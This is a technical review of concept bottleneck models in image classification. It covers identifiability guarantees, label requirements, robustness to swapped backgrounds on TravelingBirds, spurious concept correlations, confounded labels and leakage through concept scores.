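The theorem assumes that the encoder has separated the factors perfectly and that each concept depends on one learned variable, though an extension allows a block of variables. It also assumes that the concept is a linear function of that variable's features plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The features must have mean zero and be standardised within each variable's group, and features from different variables must be almost uncorrelated. With one feature per variable, this means that for some number a > 1, no two variables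 in the labelled sample have a correlation above 1/(14a) in absolute value. With p features per variable, the limit tightens to 1/(14ap).

Write $\ell=\log(d/\delta)$ and $G=p+\sqrt{8p\ell}+8\ell$. The level of penalty that matches the noise is then

$$\lambda_0=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{G}{np}}.$$

If λ is at least $4\lambda_0$, then with probability at least 1 − δ/d, every group of coefficients for a given concept is within $c\lambda\sqrt p$ of its true value, where c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)). If the size of the true group is more than twice this bound, its estimate must be the largest. All d matches are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

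Setting λ to $4\lambda_0$ and solving for n gives a sufficient number of labelled examples for an error of at most E:

$$n\ \ge\ G\,\Bigl(\frac{8c\sigma}{E}\Bigr)^2.$$

Correct matching requires E to be no more than half the size of the true coefficients.

With p = 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, a = 2 and a true coefficient of 1, E = 0.5 and c is about 4.43. The formula then gives about 3,500 labelled examples for 100 concepts and about 5,450 for 10,000. The number grows slowly because extra variables only add more chances for a misleading correlation, and the largest of d chance correlations grows roughly with the square root of log d.

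The number of concept labels grows much faster than the number of examples, because every example needs a label for every concept. The total is 350,000 labels for 100 concepts and about 54.5 million for 10,000.

The limit on correlations is the harder condition to meet. With a = 2, the limit is 1/28 (about 0.036), and the correlation of 0.6 between spurs and narrowing in the earlier example is about 17 times that. Even as a approaches 1, the limit stays below 1/14 (about 0.071), while c grows without bound. The theorem therefore excludes strongly correlated concepts, which a model is most likely to confuse and for which labels are most needed.

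The limit applies to the labelled sample, so chance correlations count too. Even if 100 learned variables were independent, a random sample would need about 11,000 examples for an even chance that all 4,950 pairwise correlations fall below 0.036. At 3,500 examples, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.06. Setting a to about 1.6 balances the correlation limit against the sample-size formula, so that around 7,500 examples satisfy both. An annotation team could reduce that number by choosing images whose variables are nearly uncorrelated, since the encoder computes the variables for unlabelled images and the theorem allows any choice made before seeing the labels.

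These are sufficient conditions, and simple cases need far fewer labels. In the worked example, each concept has a correlation of about 0.995 with its own variable. If the variables are independent, picking the strongest correlations across a dozen labelled examples would usually match all 100 concepts.

### How many labels the experiments needed

Fokkema and colleagues tested the matching on simulated data with ten factors and on computer-generated images of objects with varying position, rotation, colour and lighting. The table shows the share of concepts that the linear version of their method matched to the wrong variable. The last column gives R² with 10,000 labelled examples. R² is the share of the variation in the concepts that the matched variables explained. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are the encoders.

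| Data and encoder | 10 examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | R² at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Simulated, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

With a suitable encoder, 20 to 100 labelled examples gave nearly perfect matching. On the simulated data, changing the encoder raised the number of labels needed from about 20 to more than 1,000, so how well the encoder separated the concepts mattered more than the choice of regression. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Fokkema and colleagues tried eight penalty levels and reported the best one at each sample size. Someone with 20 labels who didn't already know the correct matching could not choose the penalty that way.

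Finding the right variable also doesn't guarantee accurate concept values. On the images, the linear method explained less than half of the variation in the concepts, even with 10,000 labelled examples. Small neural networks fitted to the same variables explained more, 65% with CITRIS-VAE and 74% with iVAE, but took about 100 times as much computing. On the simulated data with iVAE, the linear method's R² was 0.27 with 1,000 examples and 0.28 with 10,000, which suggests the encoder failed to isolate much of the information.

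The small label counts also leave out the data that trained the encoders. The simulated dataset had a million points, and the image dataset had 250,000 time steps with a record of which factors had been changed. If people had to produce such a record by hand, ordinary concept labels might take less work.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested the method in simulations that violated the theorem's assumptions, with up to 100 variables. With 60 variables and 1,250 examples, the matching error stayed low at correlations far above the theoretical limit, although the penalty then needed careful tuning and the computation took longer. The method also worked when the true relations were curves that its features could only approximate. A version based on kernels, which allow much more flexible curves, has a guarantee only as the number of examples grows without limit. No method can separate two variables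 that are perfectly correlated in the labelled sample, since both explain the labels equally well.

### Recovering only the concepts of interest

Separating every factor behind an image is a demanding first step when the user wants only ten of them. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) gives conditions for recovering a chosen set of concepts while leaving the other factors mixed together.

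They assume that each image x comes from a point z in a hidden space, through a function that maps different points to different images. A basic concept is a direction a in this space, and its value for an image is the inner product ⟨a, z⟩. The function can be highly nonlinear, so a concept that is simple in the hidden space may be a complicated function of the pixels.

Their data consist of one general dataset and several datasets that people have filtered by concept, such as pictures of dark red objects. If p is the distribution of hidden points in the general dataset, the filtered version for a concept value b is

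$$p_C(z)\ \propto\ p(z)\,q\bigl(b-\langle a,z\rangle\bigr),$$

where q is a symmetric noise distribution that allows for imprecise filtering. Comparing the filtered and general datasets shows how the chance of selecting an image changes, and this change depends only on the concept.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that about n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets are enough to recover n basic concepts, up to reordering, rescaling and shifting. About 12 datasets would be enough for ten concepts, whether the hidden space has 50 dimensions or 5,000. Most earlier guarantees required at least as many datasets as hidden dimensions, because they aimed to recover every dimension.

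The filtering is a form of concept supervision, but it can be less work than scoring every concept on every image. For example, a radiologist could collect x-rays with severe narrowing without recording spurs. The result also requires almost no assumptions about p, so the concepts can be correlated in the general dataset. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem largely excludes such correlations.

However, n + 2 is the number of datasets, not images. The identifiability result assumes each distribution is known exactly, which no finite collection of images achieves, so it doesn't determine how many x-rays each dataset needs. It also assumes that the filtering depends only on the intended concept. If the radiologist took the severe cases from a hospital with a different scanner, the selection would depend on the scanner as well as on narrowing, and the recovered direction could mix the two.

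### What identified concepts do under shift

If training has identified the concepts exactly, the concept predictor is right for every kind of image in the training distribution, including rare ones. A change in how often each kind occurs then adds no concept error, so only the label predictor's error remains in the error bound from the start of the report. But a new scanner can produce images outside the training distribution, where identifiability does not limit the concept error.

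Correct concepts also don't guarantee a correct label predictor. Bortolotti and colleagues trained CBMs to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd, using pairs that were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. They then tested the models on pairs that were even followed by odd. A model can fit the training pairs by coding each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracting the second code from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair (1 for an odd sum, 0 for an even one), but it gives −1 for the test pairs, whose sums are all odd.

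| Supervision besides the task labels | F1, training kinds of pair | F1, new kind of pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True digits with answers, for the label predictor | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels for all digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels for every digit helped, but the model still failed on most of the new pairs. The score of 0.97 is harder to interpret because the answers for the three kinds of pair in training don't determine the answer for a fourth. Either the extra supervision covered the new pairs, or the label predictor happened to extend the rule correctly. When the researchers gave that label predictor the true digits of the new pairs, it scored only 0.69 (standard deviation 0.27), so it had not reliably learned the rule.

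A model can also make accurate predictions under shift without identifying the right concepts. The program that reports a left spur whenever the knees differ flags the right patients in any mix of the four combinations. Its mistakes matter once someone uses the concepts for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that treats pedestrians as red lights. The car stops correctly for both, but if a self-driving ambulance reused its concepts and was allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it would also ignore pedestrians.

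## Why shared concepts can weaken a spurious background cue

A bird's surroundings are a typical spurious cue. If most training photographs of a species show it in a forest, a model can learn to recognise the forest, and it will then fail when the bird appears elsewhere. Koh and colleagues built a dataset with an extreme version of this problem, TravelingBirds, to test whether CBMs depend on the background less than a standard model does. The CBMs made clearly fewer errors, but the paper's explanation for this is incomplete.

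### Two hundred species on two hundred kinds of scene

The dataset reuses the 200 species and 112 concepts of the ordinary bird photographs. Koh and colleagues changed only the backgrounds:

1. They cut each bird out of its photograph, using outlines that come with the dataset.
2. They gave each species its own category of scene, picked at random from a large collection of photographs of places, and pasted the training birds onto scenes from their species' category.
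3. For the test photographs they shuffled the pairing, so that each species appeared on a different category of scene.

The black-billed cuckoo, for example, appears on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time. The scene alone identifies the species without error in the training set, but a model that used only the scene would get practically every bird wrong at test time.

The table compares the results with those for models trained and tested on the ordinary photographs.

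| Model | Species errors, ordinary photographs | Species errors, swapped scenes | Concept errors, ordinary photographs | Concept errors, swapped scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard model was the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on swapped scenes, where it trailed the best CBMs by 14.5 points. That gap is many times the spread across random seeds. A robustness claim requires this kind of comparison of errors on shifted data.

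The joint CBM was also four points ahead of the independent CBM on ordinary photographs, but the two were level on swapped scenes. Joint training may have let some information about the surroundings leak through the concept scores, which helps only while the surroundings are informative.

The rise in errors between the two conditions is harder to interpret because cutting out a bird also removes its natural habitat, a real clue to its species, and the pasted images may be harder to classify. Koh and colleagues give no results for new birds on the backgrounds paired with their species in training, which would have isolated the effect of shuffling the backgrounds.

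### The scene still determines every concept

Koh and colleagues say the CBMs have an advantage because many species share each concept. Black-winged birds appear against many kinds of background, so black wings are less correlated with any one background than a species is.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there are K equally common species and m of them have a certain concept. The correlation between the concept and the scene of one of those m species is

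$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m\,(K-1)}}.$$

For a species label, m is 1 and the correlation is 1. A concept shared by 20 of the 200 species has a correlation of about 0.21. Because the dataset includes only concepts that at least ten species have, no concept has a correlation above 0.31 with a single scene.

But a network can combine many scenes. A detector that responds to five of the 20 scenes has a correlation of 0.48 with the concept, which rises to 0.69 with ten scenes and exactly 1 with all 20. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels here, so the scene determines the species and, with it, all 112 concepts. A concept predictor could therefore fit every concept label in the training set from the background alone, and adding more photographs with the same pairing wouldn't reveal this.

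Concept labels for individual photographs would provide some evidence against a predictor that reads only the scene. If a species' males have black wings and its females don't, such a predictor can't tell them apart. Per-image and class-level labels agree 82% of the time, so the predictor would contradict roughly 18% of the per-image labels during training, though some of those labels are annotators' mistakes.

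With class-level labels, any benefit has to come from which rule the network finds easier to learn.

### Why the wing can be easier to learn than the scenes

A linear example shows how sharing concepts could weaken a spurious background cue. Suppose a model can already detect black wings and each kind of scene. The wing feature is 1 when the wings are black and 0 otherwise. Each scene feature is r when the bird is in that scene and 0 otherwise, so r is the strength of a scene feature relative to the wing feature.

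To score the concept correctly on the training set, the model needs a weight w on the wing and a weight u on each of the m relevant scenes such that

$$w+ru=1.$$

The weights on all other scenes must be zero. Many combinations of w and u satisfy the equation, including one that uses only the wing and one that uses only the scenes. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero weights, ends at the combination with the smallest sum of squares, $w^2+mu^2$. The scene then contributes

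$$ru=\frac{r^2}{m+r^2}$$

of the score, and the wing contributes the rest. Relying on the wing is cheap because one weight serves all m species, while relying on scenes takes a separate weight for each.

For the species label, suppose each species has one visual feature that no other species has. One visual weight then competes with one scene weight, so m is 1.

| Strength of the scene feature (r) | Scene's share: species label | Scene's share: concept of 10 species | Scene's share: concept of 20 species |
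|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

If the scene's share is above one half, the model follows the scene when the two cues disagree. With r = 3, the species classifier would follow the scene on every test photograph, while both concept detectors would still identify the wings correctly. With r = 5, the detectors would follow the scene too. Sharing a concept therefore protects against the scene cue only when r is low enough, and rare concepts get less protection.

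The example also shows why low correlation with the scene isn't enough to protect a concept. Suppose a concept grouped 20 species picked at random, with nothing visible in common. Its correlation with each of their scenes would still be 0.21. But no single visual feature would cover all 20 species, so the model would need a separate visual weight for each one, and the scene's share would return to the species label's 0.90 at r = 3. In the original example, a visible feature that stays the same while the scene changes protects the concept. Retraining the CBMs with a randomly assigned concept table would separate this explanation from the one based on low correlation, which would apply equally to random concepts.

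The protection also depends on how the cue correlates with the concepts. If all 20 black-winged species shared one scene and no other birds appeared there, the model could predict black wings with a single weight on the scene instead of a single weight on the wing. The concept would then be as vulnerable to the background cue as the species label was before. Koh and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to cases where the label is more correlated with the irrelevant cue than the concepts are.

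The linear model assumes that detectors for wings and scenes already exist, whereas Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a deep network whose features could change during training. The example plausibly explains their result, but they didn't test how easily the network learns each rule.

### How good is a 7% concept error?

Most of the 112 concepts are absent from most birds, so a program that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only as often as concepts are present. The 7% error is best compared with that rate.

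Always answering "absent" probably gives an error above the 10% implied by the average ratio of about 1 present to 9 absent. Koh and colleagues seem to have averaged the ratios of the individual concepts, and rare concepts pull such an average up. For example, if 12 of the 200 species have one concept and 60 have another, the ratios of absent to present are 15.7 and 2.3. These average 9, but 18% of the labels for the two concepts are "present".

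The paper's other figures also suggest a rate above 10%. On ordinary photographs, the CBMs had a concept error of 3.4% and an F1 score of 0.92. If that score pools all the concepts, the share of labels that are present and correctly detected is

$$\frac{F_1\times\text{error}}{2(1-F_1)}=\frac{0.92\times0.034}{2\times0.08}\approx 0.20.$$

Adding the positives that the model missed gives about 21%. For linear probes on the standard model, which have an error of 9.3% and an F1 score of 0.77, the same calculation gives about 20%. The constant answer would then be wrong about 20% of the time. If the F1 scores are averages over concepts, this calculation doesn't apply.

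The CBMs' error on swapped scenes was about 65% lower than that of a constant answer with 20% error, but only 30% lower than that of one with 10% error.

A model that used only the scene would do worse than the constant answer, because it would predict the concepts of whichever species had that scene in training, which is in effect a random other species. If every concept belonged to 10% of species, that model would get 18% of concepts wrong, and if every concept belonged to 20%, it would get 32% wrong. The CBMs' 7% error is far below either figure, so their concept predictors were mostly responding to the bird.

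The best CBMs got 93% of the 112 concepts right but still misidentified 48% of the birds. The 7% they got wrong amounts to about eight mistakes per photograph, compared with fewer than four on ordinary photographs. Closely related species may differ in only a few concepts, which helps explain how these mistakes could lead to so many misidentified birds.

### What the comparison leaves open

The results for swapped scenes don't include the multitask model, so they can't show whether the improvement came from the concept labels or from the bottleneck. In the linear example, adding concept outputs would leave the species output unchanged, so it would still rely on the scene. In a deep network, though, learning the concepts might strengthen the features that describe the bird, and the species output could use those features.

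The planted correlation is also unusually strong. Every training photograph fits the scene rule, whereas real data usually contain exceptions, such as a duck photographed on a lawn. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network on two versions of Waterbirds, a related test with two bird classes and two background types. Its worst-group accuracy was 39.6% when the background always matched the class in training, but 81.6% when 5% of the training images did not match. A standard model may therefore need less help from concepts when the spurious correlation is imperfect. TravelingBirds was meant to be harsh, and Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment.

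Changing the background also leaves every cue on the bird intact. A network that infers belly colour from the head, as the audit by Saralajew and colleagues suggested, can still do so when the background is a coffee shop. Low concept error on this test is therefore evidence that the concept predictor ignores the background, but weaker evidence that it uses the part of the bird the concept describes.

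Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem either. Koh and colleagues warn that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still show high concept accuracy if the validation photographs contain the same correlation.

### Later scores on swapped backgrounds

Several groups have since reported higher accuracy with new methods, but under different conditions. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Alshami and colleagues followed the original protocol, which pairs each species with one kind of scene in training and a different kind at test time. The table shows their results next to the original ones. The column for ordinary photographs gives results for models trained and tested without changed backgrounds.

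| Model | Image network | Concept labels | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, swapped scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Koh and colleagues) | Inception-v3 | No | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Independent CBM (Koh and colleagues) | Inception-v3 | Yes | 76.0% | 51.8% |
| Energy-based (Xu and colleagues) | ResNet101 | Yes | 81.2% | 58.4% |
| Standard (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet101 | No | 76.4% | 19.5% |
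| AIM (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet101 | No | 82.6% | 45.1% |
| Standard (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet50 | No | 81.3% | 50.2% |
| AIM (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet50 | No | 83.9% | 65.2% |
| Standard (Alshami and colleagues) | ConvNeXt-tiny | No | 87.9% | 59.5% |
| AIM (Alshami and colleagues) | ConvNeXt-tiny | No | 87.8% | 77.4% |

The energy-based model learns three scores, called energies, that measure how badly an image fits a label, an image fits a set of concepts, and a set of concepts fits a label. It classifies a photograph by searching for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. Xu and colleagues report that the model has a concept error of 5.5% and an accuracy of 58.4% on swapped scenes, compared with 51.8% for the best CBMs. They attribute these results to the model's use of relationships among concepts, which lets it use some concepts to correct others.

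That comparison isn't controlled, because Xu and colleagues copied the CBM results from the 2020 paper, which used a different image network. Their model also has a direct path from image to label, so it isn't a strict bottleneck. In the settings they list for prediction, the direct path has 100 times the weight of the link between concepts and label, although the energies may differ in scale. On ordinary photographs, the direct path alone reached 82.5%, slightly more than the full model's 81.2%. They didn't test it alone on swapped scenes, so it is unknown how much the concepts contributed to the 58.4%.

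The choice of image network matters more than any of these differences between methods. Standard models trained without concept labels scored between 19.5% and 59.5% on swapped scenes, and the best of them beat every CBM in the 2020 paper as well as the energy-based model. ResNet101 scored 31 points below the smaller ResNet50 on these scenes, though the two were only five points apart on ordinary photographs. Training settings may explain part of the 31-point gap, since Xu and colleagues' standard model got 82.6% on ordinary photographs, six points more than Alshami and colleagues got from ResNet101. It would therefore be unsafe to compare the two groups' ResNet101 results and credit the energy-based method with a 39-point gain.

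The comparison for AIM is fairer because Alshami and colleagues trained each network with and without it. AIM adds small networks that select which regions of the image features to keep and set the rest to zero. A penalty gradually reduces the area kept to about 25% or 35%. It uses only species labels. With ConvNeXt-tiny, accuracy on swapped scenes rose by 18 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. All four versions tested with this network gained at least 11 points, and those that kept 25% did about six points better than those that kept 35%.

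Like concept labels, AIM's training data doesn't exclude the wrong rule, since a mask could keep a corner of the forest and discard the bird. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that can use only some features will keep those that generalise best. Their heat maps support this only partly. In the most accurate version, the share of highlighted evidence on the bird rose from 74% to 85%. In another version, the share fell slightly, to 73%, but accuracy was 12 points higher than without the masks.

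AIM shows that a large improvement on this test is possible without concept supervision. These papers don't establish whether masks work better than concepts, because none of them reports results for a CBM trained on ConvNeXt-tiny or for a model that combines the two approaches.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, instead trained on the original photographs and changed the backgrounds only for the test, so they did not add a link between species and background for a model to learn. Their model, RECEM, extends the concept embedding model (CEM). It trains a separate vector to capture information irrelevant to the concepts, and pulls the CEM's vectors for the same concept in different photographs towards their average.

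They also retrained several earlier models on the same image network, ResNet34. One was Coop-CBM, which adds further loss terms to a CBM and comes from Sheth and Kahou's *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023). The "random" and "black" backgrounds in the table are Cai and colleagues' names for their test sets.

| Model | Original photographs | Random backgrounds | Black backgrounds |
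|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 74.2% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Coop-CBM | 79.1% | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| CEM | 79.0% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| RECEM | 79.8% | 64.1% | 65.0% |

These comparisons are fair among the four models, but they include no standard model, so they don't measure the benefit of concept supervision. RECEM lost less accuracy than CEM when the backgrounds changed. Its lead over the plain CBM was 5.6 points on the original photographs and 5.1 points on random backgrounds, so it was more accurate than the plain CBM in general but no more robust. Coop-CBM's five-point lead over the plain CBM almost disappeared on random backgrounds.

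Black backgrounds contain no misleading scene, yet all four models lost between 15 and 18 points on them. Most of the loss on random backgrounds therefore probably comes from the lack of natural surroundings or from the unfamiliar look of cut-out birds. Scores from this protocol can't be ranked against scores from the original protocol, where a model also has to overcome a false association it learned in training.

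## When the concept predictor learns the spurious cue

Sharing concepts between species probably weakened the background cue on TravelingBirds, but it doesn't help if a cue predicts a concept label as well as it predicts the task label. A model can then lower its concept loss by detecting the cue, and the mistake carries through the bottleneck to the final prediction. In this kind of concept-level spurious correlation, the cue may be something irrelevant, such as the background, or another concept. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on pictures from Switzerland that learns to associate cows with mountains.

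### Two concepts that nearly always agree

Suppose half of all knees have bone spurs and half have joint-space narrowing. In 95% of the training x-rays the two signs agree, meaning both are present or both are absent. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts, the correlation is twice the rate of agreement minus one, so here it is 0.90. If narrowing is hard to see but spurs are easy, a concept predictor could predict narrowing whenever it detects a spur.

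The concept predictor would be right about narrowing on 95% of the training x-rays and of any validation x-rays from the same source. At a clinic where the two signs are independent, it would be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If the task label records whether narrowing is present, task accuracy also falls from 95% to 50%, even though the label predictor has learned the correct rule. In the error bound from the start of the report, the concept error rises from 0.05 to 0.5, while the label predictor's error stays at zero.

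A standard model could take the same shortcut, because in this example the task label and the narrowing label are identical. Labelling the spurs as well might even make the shortcut easier to learn, since it trains the network to detect them.

A network might stop there because the shortcut removes most of the training loss. Concept predictors usually minimise cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693, while inferring narrowing from spurs with 95% confidence gives 0.199, a 71% reduction. To remove the remaining loss, the network has to learn from the 5% of x-rays where the signs differ.

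Those x-rays also expose the shortcut. The predictor is right about narrowing on every x-ray where the signs agree and wrong on every x-ray where they differ. This pattern is visible only when accuracy is measured separately for the two groups, not in the overall figure of 95%.

### Shapes that appear together

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher varied the correlation directly in computer-generated pictures of solid objects. The concept labels listed which of six shapes each picture contained. The training datasets differed in how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. They then tested the models on pictures where the shapes were uncorrelated.

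Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, the value in the knee example. With less training data, it dropped at lower correlations. A full dataset had 10,000 pictures, so at 95% agreement about 500 would show only one of the two shapes. A fifth of the data would contain about 100 such pictures. The number of these exceptions seems to matter as well as the strength of the correlation.

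Heidemann and colleagues also trained models on datasets where two shapes always appeared together. The table shows accuracy on uncorrelated pictures for some of these pairs.

| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Sphere and torus | 43.3% | 99.3% |
| Icosphere and torus | 43.1% | 99.5% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |
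| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

When one of the shapes was a torus, the network apparently learned to detect the torus and used it for both concepts. For the sphere pairs without a torus, it apparently treated the two shapes as one. Each picture contains two to four objects. If these are different shapes picked at random, with each number of objects equally likely, then two given shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of pictures. A model that reported a cube whenever it saw a torus would therefore be 44% accurate on cubes. A model that reported both shapes whenever it saw either one would be 72% accurate on each. The scores in the table are close to these two values.

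Accuracy sometimes also dropped for a shape outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with a torus, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77.2%, although cylinders were uncorrelated with both. The network didn't need to recognise cubes, so it may never have learned what distinguishes a cube from a cylinder.

Real datasets contain similar correlations. In the bird photographs, a blue forehead usually comes with a blue crown, and a yellow belly with yellow underparts. For strongly correlated pairs, Heidemann and colleagues found lower accuracy when the two concepts differed than when they agreed. In a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of the 903 concept pairs had enough variety for this test. For instance, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" occur only on the same sign, so test images from that dataset can't show which of the two a model has learned.

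Editing an image can separate concepts that always occur together. Heidemann and colleagues removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their model still confidently predicted concepts that describe the bill. For two of those concepts, it did so even after they removed the whole head. According to Sinha and Zhang, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) similarly found that CBMs still gave values for concepts that a mask completely hid. A model that predicts bill concepts without seeing the bill is likely to fail on a bird with an unusual bill.

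### Familiar birds with one attribute changed

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of failure on 38,400 synthetic pictures of known bird species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown often draws an ordinary blue jay. To prevent this, Bader and colleagues generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. The generator turns noise into a picture over many small steps. In the early steps, they averaged the changes to the two pictures wherever these were similar. They then gradually let the pictures develop separately and discarded the second one. An automatic checker and human annotators filtered out failures. The final set covers 33 species and 768 combinations of species and new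 attribute, with 50 pictures of each combination.

The table compares models on the 17 changed attributes that are also among the usual 112 bird concepts. The last two columns give accuracy on the synthetic birds, first for marking the new attribute as present and then for marking the one it replaced as absent.

| Model | Concept labels | Ordinary photographs | New attribute | Replaced attribute |
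|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Class-level | 95.9% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 96.1% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | Class-level | 77.9% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Independent CBM | Per-image | 81.6% | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Joint CBM | Per-image | 83.4% | 27.1% | 67.1% |
| Human annotators | – | 79.4% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The fall from 95.9% to 40.8% overstates the change. The first figure is accuracy on ordinary photographs across all labels, most of which are "absent", while the second covers only new attributes that are present. A fairer baseline would be the share of present attributes that the model detects on ordinary photographs. Bader and colleagues don't report this share, but Koh and colleagues' F1 score of 0.92 for similar models suggests that it is roughly 90%. On that estimate, detection still fell by about 50 percentage points.

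The results for replaced attributes help explain the fall. A model that identified the species and predicted its usual attributes would score 0% on both the new and the replaced attributes. One that detected each attribute in the picture would score close to 100% on both. The independent CBM fell between these extremes, still predicting the replaced attribute on 48% of the pictures. The unfamiliar look of synthetic images could make a model miss a yellow crown, but it less plausibly explains why a model would predict a blue crown that isn't there. The model was probably inferring many of its concepts from the rest of the bird. A test on unaltered synthetic birds would have shown how much of the loss came from the images themselves.

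Large pretrained models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Bader and colleagues asked several of them to choose among all the options for an attribute, such as the possible crown colours. A random choice would be right 9.3% of the time. The best model, EVA-CLIP, was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. CLIP chose the replaced attribute about 27% of the time, almost three times as often as chance. CBMs that get their concept scores from these models could make the same error.

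### When the concept labels are confounded

A concept predictor can also learn a spurious cue because the annotators' labels depend on it. Suppose one of a hospital's two scanners produces x-rays with higher contrast, and radiologists reading those x-rays record one point more sclerosis than is there. Contrast is then a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the image and the concept label. A concept predictor that adds a point for high contrast fits its labels, and collecting more x-rays from the same scanners would only reinforce the error.

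Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, propose a correction. They write the recorded concepts as

$$c=f_1(y)+h(u)+\varepsilon,$$

where $f_1(y)$ is the part that depends on the label, u is the confounder, h(u) is its effect on the recorded concepts, and ε is noise. They assume that u and ε are independent of y. Averaging the recorded concepts over all examples with the same label then gives

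$$\mathbb E[c\mid y]=f_1(y)+\text{constant}.$$

The method trains the concept predictor on these averages instead of the recorded values, then fits the label predictor. The label serves as an instrumental variable, which in statistics is a variable related to the quantity of interest but not to the confounder.

In the scanner example, suppose each scanner takes half of the x-rays at every grade. The average sclerosis score is then too high by the same half point at every grade, so using contrast no longer helps the model fit its concept labels.

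But hospitals may not divide patients so evenly. Suppose 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases go to the high-contrast scanner. The averages are then 0.8 points too high for severe cases and 0.2 points too high for mild ones. The corrected labels exaggerate the difference in sclerosis by 0.6 points, and contrast still helps predict those labels. The correction therefore doesn't handle cues that correlate with the task label in training, which are the main concern for robustness.

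Bahadori and Heckerman tested the method on simulated data where they knew the true concepts. Ordinary training left a bias that more data did not remove, and the correction brought the estimates closer to the truth. When the confounder and the label affected the data in perpendicular directions, the corrected estimates approached the true concepts as the sample grew.

They also found signs of noise or confounding in the bird data. For about 36% of the 312 attributes, a model given the photograph predicted the annotators' answers better than one given the species. Real differences within a species, such as those between males and females, would produce the same result. The correction would erase these differences because it gives every photograph of a species the same concept values. Its labels for birds are therefore much like those from Koh and colleagues' majority vote, and CBMs trained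 on those labels often missed the changed attributes in SUB.

### Concept scores that carry the background

A spurious cue can also reach the label predictor when every concept prediction is correct. Suppose a concept predictor gives a black-winged bird a score of 0.9 in a forest and 0.8 in a coffee shop, and any score above 0.5 counts as "present". Concept accuracy is perfect in both places, but the label predictor receives the scores themselves, so it can distinguish the two places. If the forest was associated with one species in training, the label predictor can use the difference of 0.1 to recognise that species. This shortcut is a form of leakage, and it fails when the bird appears somewhere else.

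The error bound allows for this because it multiplies the concept error by the label predictor's Lipschitz constant L. A label predictor that turns a difference of 0.1 in a score into a change of 1 in its output has an L of at least 10, so small concept errors no longer guarantee small label errors. Reporting only the share of concept scores on the correct side of 0.5 would hide this problem.

Two 2021 papers gave early evidence of leakage. According to Heidemann and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al.) found it in jointly trained CBMs, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al.) extended the finding to all CBMs that pass on continuous scores. Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. According to Sinha and Zhang, the highlighted areas included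 irrelevant background.

Sinha and Zhang also say that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with yes-or-no values than with continuous scores, which conflicts with Heidemann and colleagues' account. A yes-or-no value can hold at most one bit of information, so a continuous score can leak more. Still, a hundred yes-or-no values together could carry a good deal of information about the background.

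Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss makes each score informative about its concept but doesn't limit what else the score contains. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still have a low concept loss. They therefore add a penalty on

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j),$$

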